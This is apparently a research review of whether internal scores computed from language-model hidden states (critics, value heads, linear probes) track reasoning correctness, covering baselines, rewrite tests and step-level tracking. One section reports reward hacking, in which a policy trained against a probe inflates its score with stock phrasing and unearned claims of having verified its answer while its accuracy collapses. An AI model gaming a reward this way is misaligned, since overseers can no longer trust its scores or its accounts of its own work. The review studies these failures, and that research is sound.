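The critic failed badly when the limit was 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of attempts finished, and only 21% of the attempts above the threshold were correct, compared with 89% to 90% at limits of 5,120, 8,192 and 12,288 tokens. The team still trained a policy with the 1,024-token limit, using the raw score as the reward. The policy's success rate on training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its validation accuracy with a full budget fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

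Li and colleagues attribute the failure to attempts that no longer resemble those the critic was trained on, but another of their results suggests a different explanation. They gave the critic only the first 1,024 tokens of attempts written under a limit of 12,288. Of the attempts that scored above the threshold, 88% ended up correct. The policy isn't given its token limit, so the first 1,024 tokens should look the same under either limit. A promising start usually leads to a correct answer when the policy has room to continue, but almost always counts as a failure when generation stops at 1,024 tokens.

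So the critic was estimating success well under a generous token limit, but the team compared its scores with success under a strict one. Its estimates of success do not carry over from one limit to another. This mismatch would not count against the scores as a measure of sound reasoning, because the first 1,024 tokens are equally sound whether or not the policy may continue. The failure is therefore evidence about the conditions under which the critic can predict success, but little evidence about whether it tracks reasoning.

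### A near-perfect probe that failed as a reward

A more accurate score is not necessarily safer to train against. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a verifier to train the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers in an equation to reach a target. They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. On held-out puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 when pooled across puzzles and averaged 0.93 within a puzzle. Both are higher than the figures for Li and colleagues' critic, although Countdown is a much narrower task.

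The probe worked well as long as the policy didn't train on it. When the policy made 16 attempts at each puzzle and the probe chose among them, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the policy for another 100 steps with the probe's score as the reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy in the training log fell from 57% to 32%. On held-out puzzles, the accuracy of the first answer fell further, from 55.0% to 23.6%. Score and accuracy stayed close together for about the first 30 steps, so a short trial would have looked safe.

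In a second run, which started from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning, the two diverged almost at once. The policy had learned to write in a style that the probe scores highly. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the answer. The probe had learned from the attempts of a policy trained on the verifier. That policy used at least three of the seven kinds in 15% of its attempts, and the number of kinds used correlated 0.32 with correctness. The policy from the second run used at least three in every attempt, and the correlation was 0.03. In one attempt, it had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

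The correlation of 0.32 shows how such a flaw can go unnoticed. As long as correct attempts contain more of these phrases than incorrect ones, relying on them helps a probe rank attempts. The score's dependence on style became obvious only when style stopped tracking correctness. Style may not be the whole explanation, however. The hidden states came from a copy of the model that Yeung and Ramaswamy updated to the latest version each round, so the policy could also have raised the score by changing its hidden states. Li and colleagues used a separate, fixed network as their critic, so their policies could influence the score only through the text.

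Yeung and Ramaswamy found it safer to multiply the probe's score by the verifier's reward. The verifier gave at most 0.1 for a wrong equation, so a wrong attempt could never get more than that, whatever its style. A policy trained this way did not collapse, and its first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a policy trained on the verifier alone. That gain was not significant when they counted only one attempt per puzzle, and the method still needs a verifier for every attempt.

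## Does the score add anything to what the text already shows?

If an internal score, computed from hidden states, only summarises visible features of an attempt's text, such as its token count or phrases like "step by step", a short program could replace it. Researchers check this with an incremental test, which measures how much the score improves a prediction based on visible features.

### Measuring the gain

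Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain from hidden states as

gain = AUROC(visible features and hidden states) − AUROC(visible features alone).

Their visible features covered the answer given, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They proceeded as follows:

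1. Put all answers to the same prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data.
2. Fit a predictor to each group of visible features, and a second-stage model that combines the predictions.
3. Refit the second-stage model with one extra input, a prediction made from the hidden states.
4. Compare the two AUROCs on the held-out answers.
5. Redraw the prompts at random with replacement, each with all its answers, and recompute the gain. The middle 95% of many such gains is the interval.

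Redrawing individual answers would treat answers to the same prompt as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that didn't exist. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions. Hidden states on their own detected errors better on the recall task, yet they added only 0.0016 (Qwen) and 0.0040 (Llama) to the AUROC there, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple choice. All four intervals excluded zero. The recall task left little to gain, because knowing which number Qwen had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.983. (The same number could appear in both training and test answers, which may have helped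 that baseline.)

The size of a gain depends on the baseline. Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) when the baseline could use the model's whole response as well as the option it chose.

A score can also add a lot without beating the baseline. Suppose that a text baseline and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.76 and make unrelated errors. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, adding them together gives an AUROC of 0.84. Subhnil and colleagues found a milder case. Their text baseline used eleven features of the trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and its AUROC was 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion one. Their probe reached 0.81 for both. It failed their test because they had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden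 states. Adding its score to the eleven features still improved the prediction, and the interval for the improvement excluded zero.

### What each baseline can rule out

| Baseline | What it can use | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics | Length, token confidence, answer format | The score does more than summarise these statistics |
| Bag of words | Which words and short phrases occur, but hardly their order | The score does more than detect vocabulary |
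| Fine-tuned language model | The whole prefix, in order | The hidden states make something easier to read than it was for this model |

Surface statistics are the easiest baseline to beat, and fitting a poorly chosen model to them makes it easier still. Subhnil and colleagues found that logistic regression on their eleven features predicted less well than a method that can combine features non-linearly. Linear methods can also fail to fully remove a nuisance feature from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a regression to remove the part of each hidden-state entry that prompt length predicts. This removes only linear relationships, so an entry that jumps once a prompt passes 200 tokens would still carry some information about length. The paper therefore also compares its probe with prompt length alone.

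A bag-of-words classifier can't tell "A implies B" from "B implies A", but it can learn that "wait" is common in failed attempts, and it can be hard to beat. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states beat the best prompt-based baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, within the noise, at predicting whether answers to factual questions were correct. They beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper attributes this difference to refusal being the model's own decision, which its states must encode, whereas correctness depends on the world. That contrast is weaker for reasoning, because whether a step follows from earlier ones depends only on the text.

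For the same reason, a tie with a fine-tuned language model shows only that the information is available without looking inside the model. It doesn't show that the internal score tracks style, because the fine-tuned model may also have learned to judge the logic. A mathematician who read the attempt would match a perfect measure of step validity, but that wouldn't mean the measure was detecting style. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the text, so a good enough reader that also knew the model could match any probe.

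A tie between the value head and a text-only reader removes one argument for reading internal states. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses probes to predict when a safety classifier will be wrong, acknowledges that its evidence for reading internal states would have disappeared if a word-based control had matched the probe. Comparing a full-size critic with a fine-tuned reader is less informative, because such a critic is itself a fine-tuned language model that reads the prefix.

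### Forty-eight tokens into a looped model

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first posted in July 2026, Kirin used all three types of baseline. Kirin mainly studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through its 48 layers four times. Each question gave the model a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown.

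Earlier versions of the study probed the hidden states just before the line with the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising a finished answer. For the November version, Kirin generated answers to 599 new questions, used only the first 48 tokens of each answer, and excluded answers that had already stated a result. Kirin chose the 48-token cutoff without checking which answers were correct. The test set contained 412 answers to 165 questions, and 45 were wrong.

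| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Bag of words | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |

The probe beat token confidence by 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) and the bag-of-words model by 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206). It didn't beat DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same prompts and tokens. If Kirin had tried only the fine-tuned Qwen model, the hidden states would have seemed to contain information that no reader could get from the text.

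The probe's tie with DeBERTa is fragile. Some answers state more than one result. When Kirin labelled each by its first result instead of its last, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. There are so few wrong answers that changing a small number of labels can make a fine-tuned reader look excellent or useless.

Kirin then wrote 1,164 harder questions to test whether the probe was mostly detecting difficulty. The baseline now combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including the number of proof steps and which option was correct, and reached 0.681, close to the probe's 0.683. Combining the baseline and the probe gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone (interval −0.006 to 0.109). When Kirin varied how the software broke ties in splitting the questions, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 runs. DeBERTa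 reached 0.701 on these questions, so its rough tie with the probe held up better here.

Earlier versions of the combined predictor couldn't measure the gain fairly because they compressed 24,576 hidden-state entries and a handful of surface features together. This left the surface features with only about 0.01% of the weight, so the predictor was in effect the probe alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the surface features afterwards.

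Between two answers to the same question, the probe still ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time, as noted earlier, but its accuracy depended on which answer stated its result first. In 185 of all 237 available pairs, the wrong answer did, and the probe chose correctly 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it was right only 52% of the time. The probe may therefore have been detecting that the model was about to answer too hastily, which would be information about the attempt but not a check of its logic. A bag-of-words model did as well, so any signs of haste were visible in the text.

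The result also did not clearly extend beyond this task and model. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K (interval 45.0% to 61.3%) and in 57% on another version of Ouro (46.2% to 67.3%), and both intervals include the 50% expected by chance.

### Blanking out the hidden states

Some models reason without writing anything down, so researchers have no reasoning text to build a baseline from. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, which replace written reasoning with six steps of hidden states. They trained a small transformer to answer questions about these states, such as whether the model would be correct if it answered at that point. They never gave the transformer the mathematics problem.

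As a control, they replaced the states with zeros, and the AUROC for that question fell from 0.830 and 0.821 for the two models to 0.508 and 0.509. Permuting the states also removed their predictive value. In another task, the transformer had to pick the model's final answer from four options. With zeroed states it was still right 36% and 39% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, because the options leaked clues.

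These controls show that the accuracy in predicting correctness came from the hidden states, but not which information in them produced it. Zeroing the hidden states removes information about the problem's difficulty as well as any information about the reasoning. A question-only baseline would have needed the mathematics problem, which the transformer didn't receive.

A comparison within problems suggests that much of what the score picked up was problem difficulty. The team added noise to the states to create 16 alternative continuations of the same reasoning, and estimated the true value of each by sampling. Across problems, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86, but among alternatives for the same problem, the rank correlation between score and true value was only about 0.1. Sampling error in the estimates lowers this correlation, but even when two estimates differed by at least 0.25, the transformer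 picked the better alternative only about 60% of the time. The team also tried 90 ways of using various scores to choose among alternatives. The best was 0.9 points below the model's ordinary accuracy of 42.3%, although 53.3% of problems had a correct answer among 16 attempts.

### When the score and the label share errors

An incremental test can still mislead if the labels are wrong in ways the score can predict. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that label errors unrelated to a score do not systematically favour it, whereas related errors can raise or lower its measured AUROC. For example, if right and wrong answers are equally common and 10% of labels flip at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of scores doesn't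 change. Collecting more data doesn't remove the distortion caused by errors that are related to a score.

Santilli and colleagues' main example is length. Researchers often grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and, in its usual form, favours short answers. A common uncertainty measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it tends to rate longer answers as less certain. The grade and the uncertainty measure therefore agree partly because both depend on length. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of grading. Answer length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty measures under word-overlap grading, but it came last when language models did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers.

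Programs that check mathematical answers avoid ROUGE-L's bias but make other mistakes. When Kirin rechecked GSM8K answers labelled under the study's original rules, 747 of 2,400 were right but had been marked wrong, many because the model had hit the 224-token limit. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts run out of tokens, half of the 80 finished attempts are right, and half of the unfinished ones would have been right with more tokens. A score that reflects only whether an attempt finished then has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the program marks all unfinished attempts wrong, 40 finished attempts count as right, while 40 finished and 20 unfinished ones count as wrong, which raises the score's measured AUROC to 0.67.

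Marking unfinished attempts wrong is reasonable if the claim is about success within the token limit, but not if it is about the quality of the reasoning. A text baseline may not reveal this problem, because hidden states can help predict the grading failures. On Kirin's logic questions, hidden states predicted with an AUROC of 0.713 which answers the grading program would be unable to read.

Unreadable answers also made the probe look more useful than it was. Choosing among four answers to each of 39 questions, it picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features was right 35 times. On 26 of the 39 questions, avoiding the unreadable answer guaranteed a correct choice. On 32 other questions, where all four answers were readable, the probe was right 27 times and the surface-feature selector 24 times, too small a difference to be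 conclusive.

Language-model graders may be biased toward the same styles as the score they are meant to check. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much reward models' scores depend on a text's resemblance to the writing of particular language models. This resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, but 4% to 16% for individual language models. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to compute a score and grade the answers. A more independent check is to have people or a proof checker regrade a sample, including answers that the program couldn't read.

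### Changing the words or the logic

A paired test changes one thing about an attempt and compares the scores before and after. If the score measures validity, it should stay the same after a rewrite that preserves the meaning, such as renaming a variable. It should fall after a small logical change, such as reversing an inequality, if the step no longer follows. Unlike an incremental test, a paired test doesn't require the researcher to list every visible feature in advance.

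Most such tests so far concern reward models rather than value heads. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to an existing benchmark of right and wrong answers. Some rewrites could make an answer slightly worse, for example by adding quotation marks, so the study usually applied the same rewrite to both answers and checked whether the reward model still preferred the right one. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always followed the heading "Answer". Swapping these formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Format therefore explained part of its success, though 73% is still well above chance.

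A model that passes a test with one kind of rewrite may still fail with others. A reward model that the team trained lost 4.9 points on coding and arithmetic when they paraphrased the answers, but 21.9 points on average under the other rewrites.

RM-Bench, a benchmark described in *AdaJudge* (2026), varies both style and correctness. Each question has three right and three wrong answers, one of each in concise text, detailed plain text, and detailed formatted text. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer would succeed on the three comparisons where that answer was right and fail on the three where it was wrong. An overall average would hide this, so the benchmark reports the cases separately. The same design would work for a value head, with sound and unsound versions of an attempt in each style.

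It takes care to preserve the reasoning while making both rewrites equally natural. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instructs the model that writes its faulty steps to avoid words such as "wrong" and "unsupported", which would reveal the fault. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks that a classifier given only stylistic features can't reliably tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The language model doing the rewriting may also leave its own traces. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) therefore tests detectors of altered answers on paraphrases from a different model, where those using raw hidden features came close to chance. Rewrites should also keep length fixed unless the test varies length, because Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between their critic's score and length among attempts with the same problem and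 outcome.

A score should stay about the same when a trace is reworded and fall when its logic is corrupted. It needs to pass both tests, because a score that never changed would pass the first. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rephrasing barely moved the scores of two process reward models, but many traces with corrupted logic also kept high scores.

A value head's score can correctly change after a faithful paraphrase, because the policy may be less likely to succeed when it continues from text in an unfamiliar style. Monte Carlo continuations from both versions can show whether this has happened. If the score is supposed to measure step validity, however, the paraphrase should not change it, even if it makes the policy more likely to fail.

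## Does the score change when a reasoning step goes wrong?

If a score tracks reasoning, it changes when the reasoning does. A head can rank finished attempts correctly without doing this. For example, it could output 0.6 until the answer appears, then jump to 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Its AUROC on finished attempts would be perfect, but nobody could use it to find where a failed attempt went wrong. A test of tracking therefore has to measure how the score changes within an attempt and compare those changes with changes in either the chance of success or the validity of the steps.

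### What one token does to the chance of success

The rule that each new token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio follows from Bayes' rule, as Wang and colleagues show in *TPPO*. Take a fixed policy and a prefix s whose true value V lies strictly between 0 and 1, and let a be the next token. Then

Pr(success | s, a) = V × Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s)

Pr(failure | s, a) = (1 − V) × Pr(a | s, failure) / Pr(a | s).

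Dividing the first line by the second cancels Pr(a | s) and leaves the odds of success after the token. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after a − log-odds before a = log [Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s, failure)].

Suppose a policy is solving an equation and V is 0.8, so 800 of 1,000 continuations succeed and 200 fail. The next token is "only", as in "the only solution", in 40 of the successes (5%) and 120 of the failures (60%). The ratio of 5% to 60% is 1/12, and its natural logarithm is −2.48. The log-odds therefore fall from 1.39 to −1.10, which is a value of 0.25. Counting gives the same answer, since 40 of the 160 continuations that begin with "only" succeed.

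The other 840 continuations include 760 successes, so avoiding the word raises the value to 0.90 on average. Averaged over everything the policy might write next, the value stays at 0.8. At every prefix, the average next value equals the current value, so a score whose average falls steadily over a representative set of attempts must be wrong at some prefixes.

The log-odds of success at any point equal the log-odds of solving the problem from scratch plus the contributions of all the tokens so far. A perfect question-only baseline gets the starting log-odds right but captures none of the token contributions. To track an attempt, a head has to get those contributions right.

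### A critic compared with Monte Carlo continuations

Wang and colleagues tested whether critics follow these changes. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and examined the critic at five points during training. Each time, the current policy made eight attempts at each of the same 64 training problems. They marked nine anchors in every attempt, at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each anchor. They then checked whether the critic's score and the sampled success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring anchors.

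A standard critic agreed with the continuations 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The critic's score rose by 0.036 at the false claim about an equation's only solution, even though the sampled success rate fell by 0.992. In another attempt, the critic's score fell at a correct counting step that raised the success rate by 0.430.

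*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a similar failure, called value flattening. Values estimated from sampled continuations often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's values barely changed. Noise in the continuations can't be the whole explanation, because the flattening also occurred in FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing an icy grid, where the researchers could compare the critic with the true values. The flattening got worse as the grid grew.

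Wang and colleagues' remedy, TPPO, builds the sum of log-odds changes into the critic. At each token, the TPPO critic adds its output to a running total and applies a sigmoid to get a probability, whereas a standard critic estimates the value of each prefix from scratch. The training label is still only the final outcome, so the individual outputs are not guaranteed to match the true log ratios.

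To compare the designs fairly, the team held the policy fixed and trained three critics for it:

| Critic | Agreement on direction | Agreement when the sampled change exceeds one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% (49.15 to 51.79) | 51.19% (49.57 to 52.69) |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% (49.29 to 52.13) | 51.14% (49.54 to 52.74) |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% (51.67 to 53.77) | 53.94% (52.59 to 55.33) |

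The TPPO critic is better than chance but still gets the direction wrong nearly half the time. Even so, policies trained with it averaged 45.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for standard training, so large gains in training can come with very weak tracking of individual changes.

Another of the paper's results is weaker than it looks. During training, TPPO raised agreement on the sign of the advantage by 15 to 20 percentage points at the last four checkpoints. The advantage, which is used to update the policy, is here the reward minus the score. Any score between 0 and 1 gives a correct attempt a positive advantage and an incorrect attempt a negative one, so a head that always output 0.5 would also get these signs right. The sigmoid keeps TPPO's scores in that range, but the standard critic's scores are unbounded, which probably explains much of the gain.

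### How noise and spacing limit the test

Success rates estimated from continuations are noisy. When the true value is near 0.5, the difference between two success rates, each from 128 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.06. If the true value rises by 0.05, the sampled rates will show a rise only about 79% of the time, so even a perfect value head would score about 79%. A value head that was right 60% of the time would appear to be right about 56% of the time.

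Noise of this kind pulls agreement towards 50% and would not normally push it below. A result of 45.91% may therefore mean that the critic's score tended to move the wrong way. But the fall during training is hard to interpret because the set of test intervals also changed. Wang and colleagues could only use intervals where the two sampled success rates differed, and the share that did fell from 67.5% to 48.6% as the policy changed, so the later agreement figure comes from a smaller and possibly harder set. The intervals also all come from only 64 problems.

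The test can also miss changes that happen between anchors. In an attempt of 4,000 tokens, the anchors are 400 tokens apart. If the policy makes an error and corrects it within that stretch, the value may fall from 0.9 to 0.4 and return to 0.9 without the test recording any change, so the test would not reward a critic for tracking the fall and recovery. The test also leaves out the last tenth of each attempt, where the answer usually appears and the outcome is easiest to predict.

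These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't account for the standard critics' poor results. Restricting the test to changes larger than one standard error barely improved their agreement.

### Why a critic can rank well and still fail

Tracking the value within an attempt is harder than ranking finished attempts, because it often requires detecting a change of a few hundredths rather than telling a true value of 1 from a true value of 0. Suppose a critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and are independent from one prefix to the next. It will rank a correct finished attempt above an incorrect one more than 99.9% of the time, but if the true value rises from 0.50 to 0.55 within an attempt, its scores will rise only 57% of the time. In practice, errors at neighbouring prefixes are probably similar, which would help, but flattening shrinks the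 changes in the critic's scores and so makes them harder to detect.

The within-problem AUROC of 0.84 that Li and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with direction agreement near chance. Their critic may have detected large differences between attempts, especially late ones, while missing most of the small changes that led to them. Only a test of direction agreement can support the claim that the critic tracks reasoning correctness.

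A critic might score more accurately if it wrote out its reasoning first, as the critics in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) do. In the paper's case study, such a critic's score fell from 0.6 on a correct prefix to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution, and its written reasoning explained the mistake. A standard critic's scores were misleading on the same attempt. This is one chosen example, and the critic generated the explanation as text, so it is not evidence that an ordinary value head's hidden states contain the same judgment.

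### Forecasting an answer before any error

Perfect agreement between a score and Monte Carlo continuations would show only that the score tracks the policy's chance of success. That chance hardly changes when the policy makes a mistake it nearly always repairs, so a separate test is needed to show whether the score detects invalid steps.

Early in a solution, predicting failure is easily confused with detecting an error. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted which attempts would fail with an AUROC of 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error had appeared in the text. With no written error to detect, the probe must have been forecasting failure, perhaps from the difficulty of the problem. The paper instead interprets the result as a sign that models have a hidden awareness of errors.

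### The same step under different facts

One way to test whether the score tracks validity is to keep a step the same and change the facts it depends on. For example, the line "u2 = u1 + x2 = 10" is correct if u1 is 7 and x2 is 3, but wrong if the problem changes x2 to 4. A score that measures step validity should be lower after the change, and the step's wording can't explain the difference. A step's validity under a particular set of facts is called counterfactual local validity.

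*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) used an earlier version of this idea. It kept each solution fixed, swapped the question or replaced the numbers in the question, and measured how much the reward changed. Such edits can make many steps wrong at once, so we can learn little from the result about any single step.

*Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous audit, controls the edit more tightly. It uses short arithmetic problems and logic puzzles made of if-then rules, whose steps a program can check for validity. Some steps lead to the answer and others are distractors. The problems come in pairs that differ in one input, and the audit copies steps affected by that input from a solution of the first problem into a solution of the second, where they are invalid. The answer stays right if the input affects only distractors, but becomes wrong if it affects the steps that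 lead to the answer.

The audit ran Qwen3-4B on these prepared solutions and fitted two linear scorers to its hidden states. One scorer was trained on the final outcome, with every step of a solution getting the same label, and the other was trained on the validity of each step. The scorers were otherwise the same.

| Test | Task | Trained on outcomes | Trained on step validity |
|---|---|---|---|
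| Same step scores higher where it is valid | Arithmetic | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| | Logic | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| AUROC for valid against invalid steps, outcome held fixed | Arithmetic | 0.679 | 0.730 |
| | Logic | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| First invalid step identified | Arithmetic | 66.9% | 62.6% |
| | Logic | 83.1% | 96.1% |

The same-step test is the audit's main evidence that predicting outcomes differs from checking steps, but the scorer trained on outcomes passed it almost as often as the other scorer. One reason is that many edits that made a step invalid also made the answer wrong. The numbers of test cases are consistent with an equal mix of the two kinds of edit. If the mix was equal, 57% of the arithmetic cases and 67% of the logic cases also changed the outcome. A scorer that predicted outcomes perfectly and guessed on the remaining cases would then pass 79% and 83%, respectively.

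The informative cases are those where a step goes wrong but the final answer is still right. A score that tracks validity should fall in these cases, while one that only predicts the outcome should not change. The audit doesn't report these cases separately. Its second test comes closer because it compares valid and invalid steps only among solutions with the same outcome. In logic, the scorer trained on validity did far better on this test than the one trained on outcomes, so the hidden states contained information about validity that training on outcomes had largely failed to extract. In arithmetic, the difference was small, and even the scorer trained on validity was fairly weak.

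On the third test, the scorer trained on outcomes did better in arithmetic, with 66.9%. But two of the three solutions stored for each pair contain no invalid step, and the correct response to those is to flag nothing. If the test counts all three, as its definition implies, a scorer that never flagged anything would get 66.7%, so the 66.9% hardly shows that the outcome-trained scorer can find errors. The other scorer got less than 66.7% in arithmetic and only 43.8% on an unfamiliar text format. Its ranking of steps held up better on that format (0.691), so a badly placed threshold may partly explain the low score.

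The large experiments used a single random seed and artificial problems. The solutions were already written, so no policy could notice an error and recover. The experiments show that the choice of label can greatly change what a scorer extracts from the same hidden states, but they don't test a critic trained alongside a policy.

### Finding the step where an attempt was lost

Subhnil and colleagues studied attempts that models had written themselves, and their individual probes did no better than a length rule at locating failures. They sampled continuations at about 60% of the steps and counted an attempt as lost from the first step after which no sampled success rate exceeded 0.1. This gives three kinds of failure. In a capability gap, the success rate never exceeds 0.1, even at the start. In a near miss, the rate is still above 0.1 at the last point tested, but the attempt ends wrong.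 The remaining attempts are lost partway, and only these have a failing step to find.

The failing step can be valid, because a policy can fail by taking a valid step towards a case it can't solve. It can also recover from an invalid step, and continuations that reach the right answer by a bad argument count as successes. The study therefore tests whether hidden states reveal a sharp drop in value, which is closer to what a critic is trained to predict than step validity is.

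The team trained probes with three kinds of label:

| Label | What the probe learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Every step gets the attempt's outcome | Gave attempts lost partway higher scores than near misses |
| Success rates | Steps get the success rate of their continuations | Reversed that order, but found the failing step less often than a rule based on length |
| Failing step | The step at which the attempt was lost | 46.3% within two steps, compared with 46.9% for the length rule |

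The first result is the most troubling for a value head. At the end of the reasoning, a near miss has a higher chance of success than an attempt that is already lost, so a perfect value head would rank the near miss higher in every pair. The probe trained on final answers, the usual label for a critic, ranked the lost attempt higher in 76% of pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 4-billion-parameter model. With a cutoff of 0.5, it failed to flag 81% of the larger model's lost attempts and 47% of its near misses. Its scores were still well calibrated overall, because most attempts were correct and good predictions on those dominated the average.

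A probe trained on success rates for the incorrect attempts ranked the lost attempt higher in only 40% and 36% of pairs. Better labels may have helped, but this probe was also given the whole attempt, whereas the first was given only the steps up to the one being scored. The two probes also used different step weights and training schedules. The study therefore shows that both orderings can be read from the same hidden states, but not how much the labels contributed.

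The failure to locate the step is weaker evidence against the hidden states than it first seems. The team tested more than 70% of the failing steps with 16 continuations and the rest with eight, and counted a step as lost if at most one of the 16, or none of the eight, succeeded. If one continuation in five would succeed from a given step, that step would still be counted as lost about 14% of the time with 16 independent continuations and about 17% of the time with eight. When the team relabelled 815 lost attempts using different numbers of continuations, 84 changed to another kind of failure. An alignment error also meant that, for about half the attempts, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

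The token limits may also have distorted the labels. The original attempts could use 16,000 tokens, but each continuation had only 4,096. A fair test of recovery has to give the policy enough tokens to recover. If an attempt went wrong early, continuing from a prefix before the mistake might have needed more than 4,096 tokens, and the study would then have counted the attempt as a capability gap. That would exclude early failures from the set to be located and make a rule that always guesses a late step look more accurate than it is.

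### When the earlier text is wrong

A score may also respond to whether a step fits the text before it, which is a problem when that text is wrong. Kim, In and colleagues (*PAIR*, 2026) studied this in language models that solve tasks by calling software tools over several turns. They used GPT-4o-mini to put an error, such as a misread tool result, into one earlier turn and left everything else unchanged. They then compared a probe's performance on the same final turn after the original and the corrupted text.

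Probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became much less accurate after the corruption. Probes on attention patterns, which record how much weight the model gives to different parts of the text, were less accurate to begin with but declined less. Kim and colleagues conclude that hidden states reflect whether a turn is coherent with the preceding text, but what matters is whether it advances the task.

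A value head's score can change after corruption without being mistaken, because an error in an earlier turn can lower the chance of success even if the current turn is sound. Step validity is also ambiguous. A calculation that correctly uses a wrong number follows from the steps before it but doesn't bring the right answer any closer. Before researchers can call a coherence score wrong, they have to decide whether a correct step is one that follows from earlier steps or one that makes progress toward the right answer.

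To separate coherence from correctness, Kim and colleagues built a second set in which incorrect turns looked coherent and correct turns contradicted an earlier error to repair it. The hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, while the attention probe scored well above it. If the hidden-state probes track coherence rather than correctness, a policy rewarded with one would learn to continue its mistakes instead of correcting them.

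However, the paper describes this set in two incompatible ways. In the main text, both right and wrong turns follow corrupted text, but in the appendix, only the right turns do, and the wrong turns follow clean text. If the appendix is right, a probe could fail just by giving lower scores whenever the earlier text contained an error, regardless of the final turn. The attention probe could likewise succeed by detecting the corruption and giving those cases higher scores. The main text's version would rule out both possibilities.

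The first experiment avoids that problem by holding the final turn fixed, but its corrupted texts are also unnatural. The team changed one turn and kept the tool results and later turns that followed the original. In a real failed attempt, a wrong tool call usually returns a different result, and the model reacts to it. The probes may therefore have responded partly to contradictions that the editing introduced. The training results are also inconclusive. On GTA, one of the two task sets, a policy rewarded with a hidden-state probe solved 13.7% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a policy rewarded only for the final outcome, but each figure varied by about six percentage points between runs.

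## Is the signal correctness or the model's confidence, and does the model use it?

The claim that a model "knows" whether its reasoning is right may mean any of three things. Correctness may be readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states. The model may represent correctness, meaning that some internal state varies with correctness itself and not just with something that usually accompanies it. Or the model may use such a state, meaning that changing the state would change what the model writes. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a probe can read information that the model ignores, and a model can act on a state that represents something other than correctness.

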